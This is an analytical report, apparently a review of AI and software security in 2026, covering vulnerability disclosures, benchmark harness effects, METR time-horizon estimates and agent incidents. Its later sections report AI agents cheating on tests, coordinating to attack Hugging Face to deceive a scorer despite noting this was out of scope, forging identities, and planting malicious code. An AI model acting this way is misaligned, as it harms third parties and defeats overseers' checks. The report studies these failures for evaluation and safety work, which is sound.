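Whether a flaw gets fixed seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model found it. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker and publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks. Glasswing's partners, who also mostly fix their own products, had released more than 9,300 patches by October. In open-source projects, fixes depend on a stranger's report reaching a volunteer who has time to read it.

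Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaw. The ledger had two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had predicted such a rise because it expected other people to find and fix flaws while they waited in Anthropic's queue. Part of the jump may be due to bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches. But Anthropic reports the same trend and has changed its policy as a result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. Anthropic is also holding unpublished reports of serious flaws that are already past the old deadline.

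### The public count of serious flaws

Epoch AI tracked high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software makers and open-source projects, to avoid noisy reports from less reliable sources. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In a later update, it reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The July count was about five times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement, which the update had revised from 440 to 490 because organisations amend their records and severity scores after publication. An 11% revision makes little difference to a fivefold rise, but it could easily change the conclusion about a single month.

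The rise continued through the autumn. The table shows monthly counts across all reporting bodies, taken from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. The 2025 averages and the totals for the top two grades are calculated from its monthly figures.

| Month | High or critical CVEs | All CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 4,417 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
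| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,650 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 17,004 |

Other counts also rise steeply, but by different multiples. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, found that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's monthly totals nearly tripled over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252.

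### What drove the rise

The number of serious CVEs rose 54% from February to March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then dipped in April. Epoch AI notes that people were using the model to find bugs before the announcement, which may explain part of the March increase. Opus 4.6 was also finding flaws in Firefox before the announcement.

Growth was steepest from July onwards. Partners may have found a wave of flaws in April and disclosed them after the customary 90 days, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April and started its own programme for trusted partners on 7 May, so by summer many organisations were searching for flaws with capable models from more than one company.

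Few of the new CVEs are known to have been found with AI. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery. The CVE total for those six months was about 11,000 higher than half of the 2025 total, so flaws with a known AI origin account for at most a tenth of the increase. The CVEs credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of all those published this year. Both shares are certainly too low, since CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and a company that scans its own code need not say how it found a flaw. Outsiders can't tell how large the undercount is.

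Spending is the strongest alternative to the model's ability as an explanation for the flaws found. Project Glasswing includes up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE's claim about small open models weakly supports this explanation. Mozilla may also have searched much harder the second time, so its tenfold increase between two versions of Firefox may not be due only to the change of model.

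Attention and reporting habits can also change the number of reported flaws without any change in the models. A security team that reads about Mythos Preview may start an audit it had put off for years. After the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVEs in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of old bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025 although Linux had not become less secure.

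An experiment could separate ability from spending. Testers would freeze a set of codebases and have an older and a newer model search them on the same two budgets, one small and one large. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each report would then count the distinct, serious flaws. Suppose the older model found 100 such flaws for $1 million and 450 for $10 million, while the newer one found 130 and 600. The newer model would have found about 30% more flaws at either budget, and spending ten times as much would have found about 4.5 times as many with either model. Anthropic's internal test on open-source programs came closest to this, but it may not have kept spending equal across models.

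That experiment leaves out attention and reporting. An analyst could measure those by comparing organisations that had Mythos Preview with similar ones that didn't, before and after April, as long as neither group changed its reporting rules. The comparison would have a clean control group for only about two weeks, because after 23 April the organisations outside Glasswing could use GPT-5.5. AI models probably caused much of the rise, but how much Mythos Preview itself contributed is still unknown.

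### How many of the flaws attackers used

Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI found. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports VulnCheck's finding that in the first half of the year attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been found by AI. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. By then 126 of Anthropic's findings had become CVEs, and attackers had used one. By November there were 442, and attackers had used two. A rate of 1.3% would give about six, but many of the 442 are recent, and for flaws that attackers do use, the median time from publication to the first known attack is 80 days.

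Garrity takes this as a sign that AI is currently helping defenders more than attackers. It is reasonable evidence that AI-found flaws are not especially dangerous once they are public. But the April warnings were about flaws that attackers would find with such a model, and the 1.3% covers mostly flaws that defenders found and disclosed. A flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret isn't among the 1,061. If an attack using that flaw is discovered, it is usually recorded without any mention of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes one exception, in which an attacker had an exploit for an unpatched flaw and Google believes AI had helped to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

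Counts of all exploited flaws, whoever found them, bear more directly on the question. Google Threat Intelligence Group published such counts on 30 September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* gives the main results. Attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At last year's pace, they would have exploited about 85 in those eight months, so the monthly rate rose by two thirds. Among flaws that Google rates as high risk, the number exploited rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the same eight months.

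The same research found that attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed this year, or one in 431. VulnCheck's figure of 1.3% is higher because VulnCheck records far more flaws as exploited, nearly 500 in six months. Either percentage can mislead when disclosures are growing this fast. If the number of published flaws doubles and the number attackers use rises by 50%, the share used falls by a quarter. When Google counted, attackers had also had almost no time to use the flaws published in August.

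Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available, rose less, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, by Google's count. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 came in August, so the average for the first seven months was between nine and ten. The kind of attack people feared most had therefore increased little before August. One month is not enough to establish a change, though the figures may grow because Google Threat Intelligence Group adjusts its zero-day counts as it learns of past incidents.

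Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to work out from the patch how to attack systems that lack it. VulnCheck's data on how quickly attackers exploit flaws are mixed. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But in that half-year, about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, no more than before, and the share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

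### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October the PHP Foundation released patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of IIT Delhi recounts that two groups had found the flaws with AI. Calif, an AI company, used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house ones. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never got one to work.

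So models other than Mythos could contribute to a major discovery, and two teams made it at about the same time. The case also fits the June evidence that recent progress is mainly in exploits, since researchers had lacked a working attack for two decades.

Coordination failed almost at once, with details leaking before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. Nobody has established how those attackers learned of the flaws. Cloudflare saw attempts grow from thousands to millions.

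Attackers then made many attempts with no known break-ins, as standard defences got in their way, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*. Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how they had got in. The security company Dream reported the first confirmed victims, counting 25 compromised servers, some of them linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, puts the count at 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums up the situation well.

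Nearly a week after disclosure, Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* still reported 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and 11.2 million on fixed ones. Patching had surged for only two days before dropping sharply. The real number of vulnerable services is uncertain, because some suppliers patch PHP without changing its version number and over 60 million services don't state a version.

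PHP2Shell counts as two exploited flaws in Google's series, no matter how many servers the attackers took over. Such counts are the best public data on attacks, but they don't measure the number of victims or the damage.

In November, Google found a system that used several language models, with no human in control, to turn newly published patches into attacks on websites that hadn't installed them. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that this was the first such case Google had seen. Four days earlier, the FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers had used against banks and government departments. As recently as March, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, had written that it did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The system Google found also complicates the case for rapid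 patching. A programme that produces thousands of patches protects those who install them, but each patch also gives attackers a clue about how to attack those who haven't.

### Judging a warning that people acted on

Anthropic warned in May that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, exploiting flawed software would become "dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone in the world". Anthropic then declined to release it that way. In June it said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release, and it gave more defenders access instead. Few attacks are what one would expect if the warning was false, but also roughly what one would expect if it was true and the precautions worked.

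A quiet period is weak evidence against the warning if only defenders have the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts by giving the warning a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, the chance of a quiet half-year is 95%. If it is true, that chance is 80% when only defenders have the model and 10% when the model is public. After a quiet half-year, the reader should lower the probability that the warning is true to about 46% if access was restricted, or to about 10% if it was public.

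This argument is easy to abuse, since it would excuse any warning that somebody acted on. It should count only to the extent that the precautions could have prevented harm. Early patching probably did little to protect open-source software, because by November maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the thousands of flaws reported. Partners' patches may have protected more people, but there is no public data on whether attackers would otherwise have found those flaws. If the precautions did prevent harm, most of the credit would have to go to restricting access.

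Restricting access addressed only part of what people feared. It kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it did not cover GPT-5.5 or the models that attackers were already running on their own computers. The prediction that AI models in general would cause a wave of mass break-ins within months has therefore been fairly tested, and it was wrong. The number of flaws under attack rose by two thirds, which is serious but far from the "vulnpocalypse" that some commentators expected. Anthropic's narrower claim, about what would happen if anyone could use a model that is much better at exploits, has not been tested.

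Some consequences of that claim can still be checked. If Mythos Preview's findings were as serious as Anthropic said, independent reviewers should be able to confirm it as the details come out. Maintainers' ratings so far suggest that Anthropic overstated the severity. If models had made such flaws easy to find, other people should keep finding the same ones, and the duplicates and the PHP case suggest that they do. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, also gave a rough timeline when he wrote on 22 October that things would get a lot worse before they got better and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months, which runs to April 2028.

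The clearest test will come when someone publishes an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Anyone will be able to download that model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so restricted access will no longer explain a low number of attacks. The warning was wrong if, a year later, Google still counts about 18 exploited flaws a month and victims' losses have not grown.

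## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: how the test set-up changes the score

A matching score on ExploitGym would show that an open-weight model is as capable as Mythos Preview only if testers gave both models similar tools and budgets and scored them in similar ways. Results for two OpenAI models from 2026 show how much those choices matter. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark on the same day. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

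### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so a model that finishes after many wasted moves loses points.

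ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and run cost in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
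| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses give the model different amounts of memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

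OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from brief notes and a partial record of past moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

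### Which of the two scores to use

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Many launch-day reports compared Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9% on a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits making this mistake and gives 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol as the fair comparison.

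Astra also leads when both models run with the provider's settings. At maximum effort it scored 98.6% and Sol scored 38.3%, though Sol's figure comes from the public games, which seem to be easier. The harness affects the size of Astra's lead but not the order of the two models. Astra's score is about eight times Sol's in the Standard harness and about 2.6 times Sol's with the provider's settings.

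The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for judging what someone could do with Astra. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Any developer can turn these settings on. A determined user can also build a harness for a specific task. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run its own code, and Astra wrote search and planning programs for each game.

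A specialised harness can also inflate a score if its makers tune it to the test. This is less of a concern with the Provider Adapter because retained reasoning and compaction are general features.

Even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence about real work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. On launch day, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with one that had harder tasks.

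### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR bases a time horizon on a model's passes and failures at roughly 230 tasks, each with a measured or estimated human time. The curve it fits to them is

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the task's length and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its capability index. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit each model's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

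The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

Because METR fits the slope and the horizon together, results on easy tasks affect the horizon. As an experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and without them the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

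### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

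METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

A simplified example shows how one scoring rule can have such an effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of attempts at one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly on 45% and cheats on another 25%. If cheating counts as failure, the curve through these two points crosses 50% at 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 70% of attempts at the 16-hour tasks, and the curve doesn't fall to 50% until about 226 hours. The longest tasks in the example take only 16 hours, so the larger figure comes entirely from extending a shallow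 curve.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for doing the work when it only found the answer, and most real work has no hidden answer to find. Breaking a test's rules shows some skill useful to an attacker, but the horizon in hours doesn't measure that skill. METR instead relied on scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

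### The shortage of long tasks

METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 95% interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes horizons well below 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none were over 30 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks it often fails as well as tasks it can do, and METR had few that were hard enough.

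Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. The three models' intervals overlap heavily, so they give this ranking little support. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The estimates for the tasks that look longest are therefore probably too high, and correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%. A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had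 done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

In response to alarm about Mythos Preview, Marcus argued that METR's tasks could still measure much more improvement at a required success rate of 80% or 95%. That is a fair point, because the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which METR has in larger numbers. But the 80% horizon, like the 50% horizon, depends on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

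The same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

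In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks should make a model's time horizon easier to estimate, but a long horizon on tasks that a computer can score may still overstate how well the model does work that requires judgement.

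### Harnesses, providers and answer keys on other benchmarks

Harness effects also appear on ordinary coding tests. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. By comparison, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were only 1.3 points apart on CyberGym. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do.

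The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some providers returned errors or cut answers short, and one performed the same at every reasoning setting because it never received the setting. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment but doesn't normally do so, so these problems should affect its published scores less. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones, so scores from the first days after a release are especially vulnerable to them. MiniMax, an AI developer, reports a 23-point difference on another benchmark, tau-bench, depending on which interface testers used to reach its model.

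Sometimes the marking is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found faults in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. In many cases the model was right and the answer key was wrong. After the corrections, the best models scored close to 90% on every benchmark but one. The corrections involved judgement, and the questions are closed-ended, so the result doesn't mean models can do physics research.

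### Repeated attempts

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much benchmarks miss when they report only one run of one model. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Sending every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would raise the average to 88.8%. Taking ten answers from every model, and counting a question as correct if any of those answers was right, would raise it to 95.2%.

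The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", is the average cut in errors. The average score rises by about 13 points, and that gain requires a judge that always recognises a right answer and costs nothing. Fowler and colleagues say the improvement comes at matched cost, but in their detailed results the average cost rises from about 17 cents to $9.34. Most of them work at Martian, a company that makes software for choosing between models.

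The study's other correction works in the opposite direction, lowering the estimated score. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and a tester runs each one ten times. By luck alone, the best of them will get about 79% on average. Reporting that model's observed score would overstate its ability. In the study, this error inflated estimated accuracy by 1.2% on average, and by 4.5 points on one coding benchmark. A developer that reruns a test under different conditions and publishes the highest result introduces the same bias. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six settings, but the others all reached at least 96.7%, so choosing the best setting explains very little of the gap between the two harnesses.

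A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Developers sometimes publish scores that allow several attempts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If the attempts at each task were independent, Astra's success rate on a single attempt could be from 70% to 99%.

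The calculation fails when a model's successes are concentrated on certain tasks. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. If it solves each of the remaining tasks half the time, its success rate is 50% with one attempt and only 66% with five, whereas the calculation gives 97% for five. An attacker who needs to break one particular system may find that the model can't do it, however many times it tries.

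Repeated attempts help an attacker most when he can tell whether each one worked and failed attempts do him little harm. Someone developing an exploit for a program he can install at home meets both conditions, because he can test each version himself and nobody else sees the failures. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD worked in much the same way.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less on a monitored network. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, his chance of ever getting in is about 46%, even with unlimited attempts planned. Poor checking is also a serious obstacle when success is rare. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attacker's check wrongly passes one failure in ten, only about 9% of the results he accepts will be real successes. In biology, retrying can also be slow, because a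 single attempt can take weeks of laboratory work.

METR's tasks are closer to the exploit developer's situation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that all of them are scored automatically and very few punish mistakes.

### Scores as estimates of potential harm

A score understates potential harm when the tester gives the model less help than a determined user would. Small budgets, single attempts, faulty providers, wrong answer keys and harnesses that discard the model's memory all have this effect. The effect can be very large: Astra gained more than 35 points from better memory. It can also grow after release, when people build better harnesses. One such harness let Claude Opus 5 clear every level of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model. A developer that judges a model safe on its release-day score therefore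 has to allow for later harnesses.

A score overstates potential harm when success in the test depends on something an attacker won't have. Counting Sol's cheating as success overstates harm if the cheating relied on answers hidden in the test environment. A best-of-ten score does too if the attacker can't tell which of the ten answers is right, or if one failure would expose them. Publishing the luckiest run also overstates harm, but usually by much less.

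A score from a single attempt with a plain harness will therefore tend to understate the danger from exploits that attackers can test on their own copy of a program. The same score could easily overstate the danger from attacks on defended networks or from laboratory work.

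## The agent incidents of 2026: conduct that capability scores did not measure

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to work through many-step tasks on their own) attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. This differs from misuse, in which a person chooses the target. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during tests of cyber ability. They were caused partly by the agents' ability and partly by their propensity, meaning what they tend to do, which the tests were not designed to measure.

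### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents at once. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wanted to measure the full cyber ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and it meant the agents to work in isolation, without open internet access.

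Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol. OpenAI reports that by 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

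This is hard to express as a rate because the result depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But they were 58% of the agents that used the message board, and over 90% of the 533 agents active there as the attack grew joined it. The agents also recruited one another, so their decisions to join were not independent. A tester who ran each agent alone would have seen no coordination.

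### What the agents' records show about motive

Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wrote in their reasoning that they did so at least partly to get information about the automated scorer or access to it. This was the main reason for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Fortune (2026) gave a different account in late July, before outside investigators had examined the agents' records. It reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating.

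Many of these agents had tasks with no permitted solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any other method, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They attacked a company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI was not using.

Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent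 tried to.

The counts are less certain than the quotations because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acted. Still, passages from several transcripts also support the main finding that agents went ahead after noting that the attack was out of scope.

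The investigation did not cover how training had produced this conduct, but OpenAI's report offers a partial explanation. Agents first left messages for one another in May, during training tasks they could not complete because they lacked a file. The research model trained while this message board existed. OpenAI therefore had evidence of the conduct in its own logs from May, two months before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such missed warnings.

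### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake that left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, ran on 15 systems.

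These breaches are weaker evidence about propensity than the Hugging Face attack. In a cyber evaluation, testers tell a model to break into something, so a model that reaches a real network because of their mistake may still be trying to do its assigned task.

AISI's own incident is easier to express as a rate, because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

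In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The 21% figure is imprecise. If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. They were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

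The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. Because of a mistake in some prompts, the task appeared to have no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not specify how agents could use the open internet. The AISI and Hugging Face cases both involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. This does not fully explain the agents' conduct, since some of AISI's agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

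### What readers could learn from capability scores

High cyber scores gave readers good reason to think such attacks were possible. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate on the easy tasks in FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on current software and hardware, rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved a hardened AISI network in every completed run, while Sol had always failed.

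In all these tests, the testers asked the model to attack. The scores show how often an attack succeeds once the model tries. The number of attacks that nobody requested also depends on how often it tries:

rate of completed unsanctioned attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt.

A model with a much lower cyber score can be more dangerous to leave unattended if it attempts unsanctioned attacks more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong model attempts such an attack in one of every 10,000 sessions and succeeds 60% of the time. It would complete six attacks per 100,000 sessions. A weaker model that attempts one in every 100 sessions and succeeds 10% of the time would complete 100 attacks over the same number of sessions.

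Capability tests did produce some evidence about conduct, including the cheating that METR had detected in Sol. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's July finding that every model it tested had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted any out-of-scope or forbidden action towards the goal, so the figures don't distinguish a harmless shortcut from an attack on a stranger's server. Testers who want a clean measure of ability try to remove cheating, but in this case it was a useful warning.

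### A test built to measure the conduct

In September, AISI published a test of the conduct itself. It ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, where no attack could reach a live system, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. It counted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

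These are rates of completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's propensity to attack and its skill. If Sol and Astra had both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and had succeeded in 16% and 73% of those attempts respectively, their rates would be almost the same as those AISI found. But AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities, such as creating fake identities, more often than the older models, so greater skill probably does not explain the whole difference.

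AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have said no, so the 29.2% partly reflects the lack of human supervision.

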